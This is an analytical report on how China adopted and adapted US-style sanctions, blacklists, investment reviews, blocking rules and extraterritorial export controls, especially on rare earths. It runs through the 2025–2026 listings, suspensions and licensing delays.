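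Regulations issued in March 2025 widened the reach of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. According to Global Times' *China unveils regulation on implementing anti-foreign sanctions law*, they specify the "other types of assets" officials can seize and the other kinds of cooperation they can forbid. The Foreign Ministry had handled earlier sanctions under the law. The Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) first used it in August 2025, against two Lithuanian banks, after the EU sanctioned Chinese financial institutions over Russia's war in Ukraine.

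The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law has since become a legal basis for the Unreliable Entity List, which preceded it. MOFCOM's *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List* (2020) cite the Foreign Trade Law and the National Security Law as their basis. In November 2026, a ministry spokesperson explaining why eleven American firms were on the list cited the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law first. The same Chinese ministry can now use either export controls or financial sanctions, which in the United States remain separate systems under different departments.

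### Reviews of investment and technology

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign purchases of sensitive American businesses. President Ford created it in 1975, and in 2018 Congress extended its reviews to minority stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or personal data. By O'Brien's count, CFIUS had blocked at least six deals, at least three of them with Chinese investors, and many others collapsed after it objected.

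China's Foreign Investment Law came into force in January 2020, and measures for security reviews followed within about a year. They require investors to report any investment in the defence industry or in "important fields related to national security". O'Brien considers the procedure similar to the American one but much vaguer, and could find no trace online of the office that was supposed to run it. (O'Brien does not read Chinese, so the office may simply have been hard to find.)

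China had reviewed foreign takeovers for security reasons since 2011, even though these dates suggest that it was responding to the American reform of 2018. China may well have modeled that earlier system on CFIUS, in which case it copied CFIUS years before the trade war, as ordinary regulation rather than retaliation.

China moved first on technology purchases. Its Cybersecurity Law of 2016 provided for security reviews when operators of critical infrastructure bought network products, while the American executive order that lets the Commerce Department forbid purchases of information technology from foreign adversaries dates from May 2019. The American order can't have inspired the Chinese law, although American behaviour may have influenced how China used it later. The first review of an American company, the chipmaker Micron, began in 2023, after the broad American chip controls.

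### Blocking rules from Europe

China also borrowed from governments other than the United States. In the 1990s the EU responded to American sanctions on foreign companies that traded with Cuba, Iran and Libya by adopting a "blocking statute". The statute forbids European firms to comply with the American laws named in its annex and lets them recover their losses in court. Medeiros and Polk find that it largely inspired the rules MOFCOM issued in January 2021.

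The Chinese rules require companies to report foreign measures that unjustifiably restrict their business with a third country. The government can then order people in China not to comply, and anyone who loses money because another party complied anyway can sue. Chinese officials decide case by case which foreign laws to block, whereas the European statute names them. They can also take countermeasures against the foreign state, which the European statute does not provide for.

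China did not use the rules for more than five years. It issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026, after the United States had sanctioned five Chinese refineries for using Iranian oil. Pieke and colleagues explain that the order was aimed mainly at non-American companies, which had to choose between breaking American law and breaking Chinese law. Before then, a Russian bank under EU sanctions had cited the rules against a German bank in a Hong Kong court, without success.

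A few weeks before the order, the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued Decree 835, a much broader set of regulations on "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction". Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on "Malicious Entities"* explains that officials first identify a foreign measure as improper and may publish that finding. After that, nobody may comply with the measure without a government exemption. Officials can also put organisations on a new "malicious entity list" for promoting the measure or helping to carry it out.

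Two of the decree's first uses were against the EU, whose statute had been the model for the 2021 rules. Xinhua's *China to bolster opening up with better legal framework for foreign-related affairs* (2026) reports that in May the Justice Ministry declared an EU investigation of the security equipment maker Nuctech unlawful under the decree. In August it made the same finding about an EU inquiry into the online retailer JD.com, which wanted to buy the German company Ceconomy.

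### What China copied and what it changed

The table compares the instruments on the points that matter most to a company caught by one of them.

| Instrument | Trigger | Authority | Penalty | Appeal | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Entity List | Acts against US security or foreign policy interests | Committee led by the Commerce Department | Licence needed for controlled items, often refused | Request to the same committee | Goods from the US and some made abroad |
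| Unreliable Entity List | Endangering China's interests, or boycotting or discriminating against Chinese firms | Inter-agency body under MOFCOM | Trade and investment bans, entry bans, fines | Request for removal | All business with China |
| Chinese control list | Breaking end-use promises or endangering China's security and interests | MOFCOM | No dual-use items | Request for removal | Chinese dual-use items, from any country |
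| US financial sanctions | A declared emergency, or conduct named by Congress | President and Treasury | Frozen assets, no dealings with Americans, entry ban | Petition to the Treasury, then the courts | Americans, and in practice most dollar payments |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Foreign restrictions on China or interference in its affairs | Foreign Ministry, MOFCOM and other departments | Frozen assets, blocked transactions, visa bans | No court review | People and property in China, and lawsuits there |
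| US investment review | Foreign stakes in sensitive businesses | CFIUS, then the president | Conditions, a block or a forced sale | Courts review procedure only | Businesses in the US |
| Chinese investment review | Foreign investment in defence or other security fields | Office led by the state planning agency | Conditions, a block or a forced sale | Decision is final | Investments in China |
| US technology-supply review | Risky technology from foreign adversaries | Commerce Department | Ban or conditions | Courts | Purchases and use in the US |
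| Chinese cybersecurity review | Purchases that may affect national security | Cyberspace Administration | Ban on purchases by critical infrastructure | No route specified | Sales to operators in China |
| EU blocking statute | US laws named in an annex | European Commission and member states | National fines, damages claims | Exemption on request, then the courts | EU citizens and companies |
| Chinese blocking rules | Any foreign measure that officials find unjustified | MOFCOM, with other departments since 2026 | Fines, damages claims, countermeasures | Exemption on request | Chinese citizens and companies, and since 2026 any organisation |

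China copied American penalties more closely than the grounds or procedures for imposing them. Its sanctions law includes OFAC's usual penalties almost unchanged but does not require the declaration of an emergency. O'Brien finds that American sanctions law often cites human rights or international stability, whereas the Chinese texts cite only China's own interests and the wrongs others have done to it.

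Such retaliatory clauses help China reconcile its own sanctions with its objection to unilateral ones. American law also provides for retaliation. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 requires the US government to retaliate when another country violates US rights under a trade agreement. China's Tariff Law of 2024 similarly allows the country to set tariffs based on "reciprocity principles". China's innovation was to include retaliation in its sanctions and blacklist rules, whereas the American equivalents mostly refer to threats and misconduct.

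Officials have wide discretion in both countries. An American president can extend a national emergency for decades, and companies on the Entity List rarely succeed in court. But a person under American sanctions can sue the Treasury, and OFAC issues licences for exceptions. Decisions under China's sanctions law are final, and the Foreign Relations Law of 2023 also bars courts from reviewing countermeasures. Chambers' *Sanctions 2026*, a guide for lawyers, says that Chinese sanctions law offers no licences for exceptions.

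China's government can also quietly drop a sanction when it becomes inconvenient. It sanctioned Marco Rubio when he was a senator, then needed to talk to him when he became US secretary of state. The sanction "appeared to be lifted", in Medeiros and Polk's words.

### What the listings did

Medeiros and Polk built a database of every Chinese action since 2018 to develop, test or use these instruments. They explain their method only briefly, so it is unclear how they handled doubtful cases. They count 38 designations under the Unreliable Entity List by March 2025, all of American firms, and classify 95% of those firms as involved in defence trade with Taiwan. The exceptions are PVH and Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines.

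Their chart of the cases shows that China listed five firms in 2023 and 2024 combined, then 33 in the first ten weeks of 2025. It also shows that the 95% figure describes the firms better than it describes China's reasons for listing them. MOFCOM cited arms sales to Taiwan for 26 of the 38 listings, or 68%. It gave no specific reason for listing ten defence firms on 4 March 2025, and Medeiros and Polk interpret those listings as retaliation for tariffs. They also note that the January batches, which officially concerned Taiwan, followed new American controls on AI chips.

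China used the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law nine times in 2021–2023 and eleven times in 2024 alone. These counts are not comparable with the 38 designations, because one use of the law can cover many targets. Eight of the uses in 2024 targeted a total of 54 American defence companies. The other three targeted two American politicians and several Canadian human rights groups.

Most of these listings did little material harm because the United States has long forbidden arms sales to China, so its defence firms had hardly any Chinese business to lose. Many of the firms were also already under Chinese sanctions. When a company did have something to lose, China usually chose its target narrowly. For example, it listed Boeing's defence subsidiary but not its airliner business. China also fined Lockheed Martin and a Raytheon subsidiary twice the value of their recent arms contracts with Taiwan, but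 it is difficult to collect a fine from a company that has no business in China.

Suppliers are more exposed than the defence firms they sell to. In May 2024 MOFCOM publicly warned Caplugs, an American maker of components with factories in Shanghai and Hangzhou, for passing goods bought in China to Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, but it took no further action. A defence firm can ignore a ban on doing business in China more easily than the risk that its suppliers will stop selling to it to protect their factories there. Illumina also had business at risk. In March 2025 China barred it from exporting its sequencing machines to the country, though Medeiros and Polk expected its operations inside China to be unaffected.

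In October 2025 MOFCOM added to the Unreliable Entity List TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out how they were made and by whom. Its analysts had found foreign-made components in Huawei's AI processors, the kind of evidence officials need to enforce export controls. The listing forbade organisations in China to do business with TechInsights or give it information. A research company that depends on access to Chinese products and customers has more to lose from such a ban than a missile maker does.

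### The June 2026 listings and after

The US Defense Department keeps a separate blacklist of companies it considers helpful to China's military. In early June 2026 it added dozens of names, including Alibaba and Baidu, two of China's largest AI developers. On 22 June MOFCOM put ten American firms on the Chinese control list, and the Finance Ministry barred government agencies from buying the products of 46. MOFCOM said it was responding to the American additions. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* (Kok, 2026) reports that several of the ten make drones or other military equipment. Two others, MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, are central to American efforts to produce rare earths without China.

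China's procurement ban resembles the Pentagon's list more closely than its export control list does, since the main legal effect of the Pentagon's list is to keep the department from buying from the companies on it. The ban's targets included subsidiaries of Lockheed Martin and Raytheon, which American law already prevents from selling weapons to China. The control list went further than the American action that prompted it by cutting firms off from Chinese goods, wherever the seller is based. Exporters with a special and genuine need can still ask for approval (Tao and Qi, 2026, *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*).

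MP Materials, whose largest shareholder is the Pentagon, runs the only active rare earth mine in the United States, which produces more than 10% of the world's output. But analysts who spoke to Kok thought the ten listed firms depended little on China and called the response calibrated. China had also restricted exports of rare earth processing equipment since December 2023, so MP Materials may have lost access to little that it could still buy. One analyst noted that Nvidia and the other big chipmakers were not on the list, even though listing them would have hurt both sides much more because of their business in China.

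In August 2026 China used its sanctions law against organisations that help the United States enforce its restrictions. The US Department of Homeland Security had just added 43 Chinese companies to its forced-labour list, bringing the total to 187, as China Daily's *US blacklisting slammed as destructive bullying* (2026) reports. Days later MOFCOM banned anyone in China from dealing with six American entities because they had supported sanctions over Xinjiang. Global Times' *No need to show courtesy to the enforcers and accomplices* (2026) lists among them Applied DNA Sciences, which tests the origin of cotton, and Altana Technologies, which uses AI to trace supply chains. Both sell evidence that American customs officers rely on. China listed TechInsights for similar reasons.

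China has also used the lists as bargaining concessions. As part of its truce with Washington, it suspended the April 2025 measures against eleven firms on the Unreliable Entity List and sixteen on the control list. In November 2026 it extended both suspensions, but only by two months. The suspensions stop short of removing the firms from the lists. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) says that Chinese companies may apply to do business with the eleven and that officials will review each application. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) describes a similar procedure for dual-use exports to the sixteen. The firms therefore seem to have moved from a ban to something like a licensing requirement, which China can tighten again without passing a new law.

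### New laws in 2026

Decree 835 was one of three sets of regulations that the State Council issued in the spring of 2026. Another, Decree 834, covers the security of industrial and supply chains. It allows investigations and trade or investment bans against foreigners who harm Chinese companies by breaking "the normal principles of market transactions", wording close to that of the Unreliable Entity List. Pieke and colleagues warn that even research into Chinese supply chains could now be illegal, which would threaten the firms that check suppliers for foreign buyers. American companies need such checks to comply with forced-labour rules and some export controls.

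Decree 837 covers Chinese investment abroad. Officials can use it to retaliate against governments that restrict Chinese investors, control how Chinese companies transfer staff, technology and data overseas, and unwind completed deals. The United States has limited its own investors' stakes in Chinese AI and chip companies since January 2025, so both countries now regulate outgoing investment. The American rules are meant to keep money and expertise from helping a rival, while the Chinese rules are also meant to stop successful companies from moving beyond Beijing's control.

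The Russian newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* reported in July that a further draft law would let Chinese prosecutors sue foreign organisations and individuals who harm China's national interest. In June the vice-premier He Lifeng promised a legal shield for China's financial system, which could help defend against American sanctions, according to *China vows new legal shield that could counter US sanctions* (Ma, 2026).

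For years, the grounds for restricting trade in China's Foreign Trade Law closely followed the general exceptions in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, such as protecting health or conserving scarce resources. An amendment in force since 1 March 2026 departs from that model by also allowing restrictions "under other circumstances, if necessary".

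## How China copied rules that reach goods made abroad

An ordinary export control is hard to enforce once the goods have left the country. The buyer can resell them or build them into something else, and the exporting state has no customs officers abroad. To deal with this, the United States claims legal authority over some goods that have never been on its territory. China long objected to the practice, but in 2024 and 2025 it adopted much of it, mainly for rare earths.

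### The American rules

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, American export controls cover everything inside the United States and American goods anywhere in the world. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain enough controlled American content (the de minimis rule) or are the "direct product" of certain American technology or software (the foreign direct product rule).

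Under the de minimis rule, the exporter divides the value of the controlled American content in a product by the product's total value. For most destinations, BIS claims authority if the share is above 25%. The limit is 10% for a few countries, including Iran and North Korea, and for some sensitive goods any amount is enough. For example, certain foreign-made chipmaking machines come under American control if they contain a single controlled American chip and are going to China.

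A percentage was no use against Huawei, which designed its own chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. The finished chips contained hardly any American parts, but their production depended on American software and machines. In May 2020 BIS therefore extended the foreign direct product rule to cover them, as the law firm Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020) explains. BIS marked Huawei and its affiliates on the Entity List with a special footnote and published guidance, *General Prohibition No. 3*, in the form of questions for suppliers. For a Taiwanese chip factory, the main ones were:

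1. Does the factory know that the chip is going to a company with the footnote?
2. Did such a company design the chip?
3. Does the factory rely on equipment that is itself the product of certain American technology or software?

A factory that met all three conditions needed an American licence. Advanced chips nearly always met the third, because the guidance counted any equipment essential to production, even for testing. In August 2020 BIS dropped the second condition so that Huawei could not buy chips that someone else had designed. BIS's *Foreign Direct Product Rules* describes a version that depends on the technology or the factory, and on the customer.

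BIS reused the method in 2022, writing similar rules for Chinese organisations involved in advanced computing and, less than a day after Russian forces invaded Ukraine, for Russia and Belarus, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

The 50% rule of September 2025 dealt with a different gap. Until then, an Entity List restriction applied to the company BIS had named but not automatically to its separately incorporated subsidiaries. The new rule extended it to any company in which listed firms together owned half or more. The US Treasury had long applied a 50% test to its financial sanctions. BIS suspended its rule after about six weeks.

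### From a deleted draft to Article 49

China first considered a similar content rule in June 2017, before the trade war and three years before the Huawei rule. MOFCOM's draft export control law would have covered the re-export of foreign products in which controlled Chinese items made up a certain percentage of the value. The draft also allowed retaliation against countries whose export controls discriminated against China. Legislators deleted both provisions in December 2019. *China Releases Second Draft of Export Control Law for Public Comment* (2020), by the law firm Covington, found it unclear why they had dropped the re-export rule and predicted that it might return in later regulations.

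The Chinese lawyer Zhao (2020), in *China New Draft Export Control Law*, welcomed the deletion. Zhao thought the 2017 draft had a "strong US export control flavor" and interpreted the change as self-restraint during the trade war. Zhao also objected that a re-export rule would be difficult for China to enforce and might harm the export markets for Chinese products.

The National People's Congress' *Export Control Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020), passed that October, did not settle whether China's controls reach goods made abroad. It requires foreign buyers to promise not to pass controlled items to anyone else without Chinese consent, which covers the item itself but not necessarily a product made from it. The law also mentions re-exports without defining them, as the law firm Fangda Partners' *China's New Export Control Law* points out, and leaves the details to later regulations.

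The State Council issued those regulations in 2024 as the *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls*. Article 49 lets MOFCOM apply Chinese rules to people outside China who supply any of three kinds of goods to others outside China: foreign-made dual-use items that contain specified Chinese ones, foreign-made items produced using specified Chinese technology or other dual-use items, and the specified Chinese items themselves. The words "other dual-use items" could cover goods made on Chinese machines, much as the American rule covers chips made on American ones.

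Article 49 by itself requires nothing of foreign firms. Under it, MOFCOM "may" require them to comply, and it sets no percentage. The law firm Covington's *China Promulgates New Dual-Use Export Control Regulations* (October 2024) noted that the regulations did not indicate which items MOFCOM would choose or how it would use its new power.

### The third-country clause of December 2024

The regulations took effect on 1 December 2024, and China began to claim authority over foreign resellers two days later. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024) banned exports of dual-use items to the American military and, in principle, exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to anyone in the United States. It also made people in any country legally liable for passing Chinese-made items to American buyers in breach of these bans.

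This clause corresponds to the American claim over American goods wherever they are. A German trader who buys Chinese gallium and ships it to Texas breaks Chinese law. The clause does not cover a German company that first turns the gallium into a component, unless the component still counts as a Chinese item.

*China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, by the law firm White & Case, dates China's first use of such authority to October 2025 instead. The difference may be a matter of definition, since the 2024 clause threatened foreigners with liability but created no procedure for them to apply for a licence, and it did not cite Article 49.

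According to South Korean press reports cited by Geopolitechs, China also sent letters to South Korean companies after MOFCOM introduced rare earth controls in April 2025. The letters told makers of products such as transformers, batteries and medical devices not to sell equipment containing Chinese heavy rare earths to the American military or its contractors, and threatened unspecified sanctions. Geopolitechs compares them with BIS's "is informed" letters, which impose a licence requirement on an individual company by notifying it directly.

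### Announcement No. 61

On 9 October 2025 MOFCOM went much further. Its Announcement No. 61 requires foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before they send certain goods from one foreign country to another. Under the official text, MOFCOM's *商务部公告 2025 第 61 号* (2025), goods need a licence if they meet any of these tests:

- **Content.** A foreign-made magnet or sputtering target on MOFCOM's list needs a licence if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of its value. (A sputtering target is a piece of material that chipmakers bombard with ions to deposit a thin film on silicon.)
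- **Technology.** Any item on the list needs a licence if someone made it abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating, smelting or recycling rare earths, or for making magnets.
- **Origin.** Any item on the list needs a licence if it originally came from China.

English accounts of the technology test disagree. One translation, MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), adds a requirement that the item use Chinese rare earths. White & Case applies the test only to the metals and similar materials, while the law firm Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* applies it only to magnets and targets. The Chinese text covers all of these and does not require Chinese rare earths. A magnet made entirely from Australian ore could therefore need a Chinese licence if its maker used Chinese know-how.

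Whether MOFCOM grants the licence depends on the customer and the use. It will in principle refuse licences for foreign military users, military uses, and firms on the Chinese control list or a separate watchlist, including their subsidiaries and branches in which they hold 50% or more. It decides case by case if the goods are for research on AI with potential military uses, or will help to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for such chips. These rules give MOFCOM influence over the supply chain for advanced chips without an announced ban.

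### A worked example

Suppose a Japanese factory makes a magnet worth $1,000 and sells it to a German company. It contains $150 of Chinese neodymium and $2 of Chinese dysprosium, which helps magnets keep their strength at high temperatures. The official list of content that counts has 13 entries, including metallic dysprosium, terbium, samarium and some of their alloys and oxides. Neodymium is not one of them, so only the $2 counts:

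2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

The share is twice the Chinese threshold, so the factory needs a licence from MOFCOM. Under an American-style 25% threshold, it could have used up to $250 of controlled content without one, and even under the stricter 10% threshold, it could have used $100.

The list covers samarium-cobalt magnets, and neodymium magnets only if they contain terbium or dysprosium. If the Japanese factory used neither metal, the magnet would be outside the rule however much Chinese neodymium it contained.

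The list also includes parts, components and assemblies that contain a covered magnet. If the German company builds the magnet into a motor worth $1,500, the dysprosium is still 0.13% of the motor's value, and the company needs a licence to export it from Germany to anywhere except China. In a $5,000 motor, the share falls to 0.04%, below the threshold.

It is less clear whether the rule covers complete machines. The list goes no further than assemblies, but a standard notice that sellers must give their customers refers to any product that can be used independently. The notice also sets the threshold at more than 0.1%, while the announcement sets it at 0.1% or more. This uncertainty matters to a company like ASML, whose lithography machines contain many parts. Geopolitechs cites a report that ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for help.

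### How the scope and exemptions compare

China's Announcement No. 61 covers far fewer products than the American rules, but it covers them on almost every route. BIS's rules usually depend on where a foreign-made product is going or who will get it, so a sale between two American allies seldom needs a licence. The Chinese rule requires one whether a covered product is shipped from Japan to Germany or to the United States.

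China's 0.1% threshold is far below the usual American 25%, but American law sets a zero threshold for certain equipment sent to certain destinations. BIS waives one of its zero thresholds for chipmaking equipment if the exporting country controls the same equipment itself, which rewards allies that adopt American policy. The Chinese announcement has no exemption for friendly countries, and one would be hard to design because hardly any other government restricts rare earths in the same way.

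A humanitarian exemption lets exporters supply goods for emergency medicine, public health emergencies and disaster relief without a licence, provided they email MOFCOM within ten working days of the export.

The two 50% rules also differ. The American rule applies to listed companies' affiliates in general, while White & Case thinks the Chinese rule probably applies only to goods under Announcement No. 61. The Chinese rule does not apply to the Unreliable Entity List. The American rule adds together the stakes of several listed owners, whereas the Chinese text mentions only a listed firm's own holdings. China had not published its watchlist when it announced the rule, so companies could not check whether a customer's parent was on it.

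### What enforcement takes

To make foreign firms obey such a rule, a state must be able to find out what is in their goods and who buys them, and to punish firms that disobey. It also helps if the firm's own government cooperates.

The United States can seriously harm a foreign chipmaker, which would struggle to stay in business if BIS cut it off from American tools and design software. Evidence of violations is harder to get, and some of it comes from outside the government. According to Geopolitechs, TechInsights found foreign components, including some from TSMC, in a Huawei AI processor, which led to a Commerce Department investigation and a possible $1 billion fine for TSMC. Washington also puts pressure on other governments. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, threatens countries that tolerate evasion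 with import restrictions and new licence requirements.

China would gather most of its information from the companies themselves. Each seller must tell the next buyer what percentage of the product's value consists of controlled Chinese rare earths, and the buyer must do the same when reselling it. This could work, though slowly, if the companies are honest. But a seller can lie, and although a laboratory can measure the dysprosium in a magnet, it cannot easily tell which country the metal came from. China dominates refining, so officials can reasonably suspect that undocumented material is Chinese, which reduces the problem.

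Inspections abroad would be a useful check. The 2017 draft law allowed them, but the 2019 draft removed them (Mayer Brown, 2020). The 2024 regulations again mention on-site checks of end users, but other governments would have to let Chinese officials in. China has a weak claim to such access because the same regulations forbid Chinese companies from accepting foreign export control inspections without MOFCOM's consent. However, MOFCOM needs no one's permission to put buyers on its watchlist if they refuse to cooperate.

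Punishment is China's stronger point, at least under the content test. Even if China cannot collect a fine from a magnet maker that needs Chinese dysprosium every month, it can threaten to withhold the next shipment. China has less leverage under the technology test, because a company that already has Chinese know-how and buys its minerals elsewhere may need nothing more from China. Beijing could still threaten any sales the company makes in China.

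China can therefore probably make large manufacturers comply where they depend on its minerals, but it would have trouble catching small traders or companies that have stopped buying from it. This is largely untested, because China suspended the provisions on goods made abroad before they were due to begin on 1 December 2025.

### How strong the evidence of copying is

The evidence that China imitated American rules is stronger here than for the blacklists and sanctions laws. Unlike end-user checks, claims of authority over foreign-made goods based on their content or the technology used to make them are very rare. China adopted both claims, and also claimed authority over its own goods wherever they are. Geopolitechs matches each part of Announcement No. 61 to a paragraph of the American regulations and concludes that China drew on the American rule.

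The 2017 draft shows that Chinese officials were already considering a percentage-of-value rule, which a Chinese specialist recognised at the time as American in style. The officials are therefore unlikely to have come up with the design independently while looking for a way to retaliate in 2025. The chip controls of 2022 came too late to have given them the idea, though those controls and the Huawei rule may have persuaded them to revive it.

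China's watchlist of buyers whose end use it cannot verify also resembles BIS's Unverified List. Announcement No. 62, issued on the same day as No. 61, forbids Chinese citizens from helping foreign rare earth producers without a licence. Geopolitechs compares this with the Biden administration's ban on Americans supporting advanced chipmaking in China.

Some of the Chinese rules match the American ones less closely than claimed. Geopolitechs calls the two countries' thresholds for advanced chips nearly identical. The 14-nanometre figure is close, but China's threshold for memory is 256 layers, while BIS's 2022 rules set it at 128. The 0.1% threshold has no obvious American source either. Chinese officials seem to have copied the structure of the American rules and chosen numbers that suited a material factories use in tiny amounts.

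The 50% rule is the clearest case of quick copying. Jones Day and White & Case both interpret the Chinese version as a direct response to the American one, and Jones Day finds no earlier rule of this kind in Chinese export control regulations. About an hour after BIS announced its rule, MOFCOM promised "necessary measures". The Chinese rule followed ten days later, on the first working day after a national holiday. Ten days is very little time to write all of Announcement No. 61, with its lists, notices and licensing procedure, so officials probably had most of it ready and added the ownership clause.

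MOFCOM gave a different reason for the announcement, saying that foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users. Jia, Jiang and colleagues (2025), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, concluded from the ministry's statements that the October measures both responded to recent American restrictions and further developed China's own system. The long preparation and sudden timing support both conclusions.

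### What is suspended

The two governments suspended several of these rules in November 2025 as part of their truce, and extended the suspensions a year later. The position in early December 2026 is as follows:

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| US de minimis and foreign direct product rules | In force |
| US 50% rule | Suspended through 10 January 2027 |
| Article 49 of China's 2024 regulations | In force |
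| Announcement No. 46: ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |
| Announcement No. 46: ban on gallium and other materials for the US | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Announcement No. 61, including China's 50% rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

The American date comes from BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) gives the same date for China's October 2025 controls. Global Trade Alert's *China* records that Announcement No. 61 will take effect the next day unless China postpones it again.

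China has suspended only part of Announcement No. 46. The ban on supplying the American military remains, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). The third-country clause also covers breaches of that ban, so a foreign company that passes Chinese dual-use items to an American military user still risks punishment in China.

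## How mineral licensing works as retaliation

China's rules on goods made abroad have force mainly because foreign factories need its minerals. Beijing began to use that dependence against the American chip controls in 2023, when it required its exporters to get a licence before shipping certain metals. In December 2024 it banned gallium sales to the United States outright, but it did far more damage in April 2025 by requiring licences for seven rare earths. Within weeks, some foreign carmakers had to stop production lines.

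### Why refining matters more than ore

The 17 rare earths occur together in the same rock or clay and are so chemically alike that separating them can take hundreds of stages. A mine sells a mixed concentrate. A refiner splits it into individual oxides, and other plants turn the oxides into metal, alloy and finally magnets. China's share of the world total rises along this chain. In 2024 China mined 60% of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91% of them, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* puts China's share of the magnets at about 94%.

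A country that opens a mine but no refinery may end up sending its ore to China, as the American company MP Materials did until 2025. Equipment is another obstacle. The IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026) finds only one supplier outside China for the machines used in grain boundary diffusion, a heavily patented process that improves magnets. That supplier's machines reportedly cost more than ten times as much as Chinese ones.

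Ore still matters for the heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium. A geologist told S&P Global that China "got lucky" with clays that are cheap to mine and rich in these metals. But China has used up much of its own clay, and its refiners now depend on Myanmar, according to *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains* (Sanderson 2026), a study for the British think tank RUSI. In October 2024 a rebel group, the Kachin Independence Army, seized important mines near the Chinese border and put a 20% levy on exports. Shipments to China in March 2025 were 89% lower than a year earlier. China closed border crossings, the two sides negotiated, and trade recovered in April. Control of the ore gave the rebels leverage over China for a few months, but they could not hold out for long, presumably because they had few other buyers.

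### What the minerals do

A shortage of these minerals would hurt the industries around AI chipmaking, but it would not directly stop factories from making AI processors, which consist mostly of silicon. Germanium is used in the optical fibre that carries data between data centres, and gallium compounds are used in lasers, power chips and radio chips. Chipmaking machines use strong rare-earth magnets in the motors that position the silicon, and yttrium compounds protect the inside of some etching tools. Weapons makers need nearly all of these materials.

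| Mineral | Licence needed since | China's share of world output | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | August 2023 | 99% of primary metal | Chips for telecommunications and defence, lasers |
| Germanium | August 2023 | About 60% | Optical fibre, infrared lenses, satellite solar cells |
| Graphite | December 2023 | Largest refiner | Battery anodes |
| Antimony | September 2024 | 36% of mining | Flame retardants, lead batteries, ammunition |
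| Seven medium and heavy rare earths | April 2025 | 85% of all rare earth refining | Heat-resistant magnets, jet engine coatings, lasers, missile guidance |

China mines little more than a third of the world's antimony, but processing gave it a stronger position for retaliation than its share of mining suggests. It supplied 66% of American imports of antimony oxide in 2021–24, while the United States mined no antimony, according to US Geological Survey figures in *Antimony* (Klochko, 2026).

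### From gallium to the heavier rare earths

MOFCOM announced export licensing for gallium and germanium in July 2023, for graphite that October and for antimony in August 2024. Medeiros and Polk describe these early restrictions as largely ad hoc reactions to American and allied measures. The December 2024 ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony went further than licensing but applied only to the United States. The notice announcing the ban also required stricter checks on who would use graphite exported there and for what purpose, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

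In February 2025 MOFCOM answered a new 10% American tariff by requiring licences to export 25 products made from tungsten, indium, bismuth, tellurium and molybdenum. Medeiros and Polk note that, unlike earlier moves, the rule took effect immediately and covered exports to every country. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, MOFCOM added samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The IEA calculates that the number of mineral customs codes under Chinese export controls has tripled since 2023.

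The April rule left out neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare earths in most magnets, but it covered magnets that also contain dysprosium or terbium, which many car motors need. The law firm Pillsbury's *China Suspends Export Controls* points to an exemption for electronic components and products made from such magnets. A foreign company that could not get the magnets might therefore still be able to buy finished parts made with them in China.

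### How a licence slows supply

The Chinese supplier applies for the licence, but its foreign customer has to provide much of the evidence. A magnet seller's guide, Advanced Magnets' *Export License for Rare Earth Magnets, Dual-use Items*, describes the procedure:

1. The customer sends the supplier a signed original certificate naming the end user and the end use, with a description of both companies.
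2. The supplier files the documents with the provincial commerce department, which checks that they are complete and passes them to MOFCOM within two working days.
3. MOFCOM reviews the application, usually within 45 working days but sometimes longer.
4. If MOFCOM approves, it issues the licence within one working day.

Forty-five working days is nine weeks, but suppliers told the consultancy Adamas Intelligence that customers should start three to four months before they need the goods.

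A licensing system can do serious harm without reducing a country's total exports. A factory that holds six weeks of magnets and waits nine weeks for a licence stands idle for three, even if MOFCOM then approves the full request. If the supplier ships the backlog afterwards, the annual trade figures will show no loss.

MOFCOM can also approve some suppliers before others. According to the trade report *Export licenses for at least six rare earth magnetic material enterprises*, at least six Chinese magnet makers had licences by 18 May 2025, six weeks into the rare earth controls, while applications from China Northern Rare Earth and other large companies were still pending. A foreign factory's access to supplies therefore depended partly on which of these firms it bought from.

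Buyers find it hard to tell whether a delay is a punishment or a paperwork problem. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), which helps European companies with applications, says that incomplete or inconsistent documents are among the most frequent causes of delay. This ambiguity gives officials some of the deniability they had when China used informal sanctions, before it had these laws. It also makes slow approval in any one case poor evidence of retaliation. Some of the delay in the spring of 2025 may have occurred because the office processing applications suddenly received far more of them.

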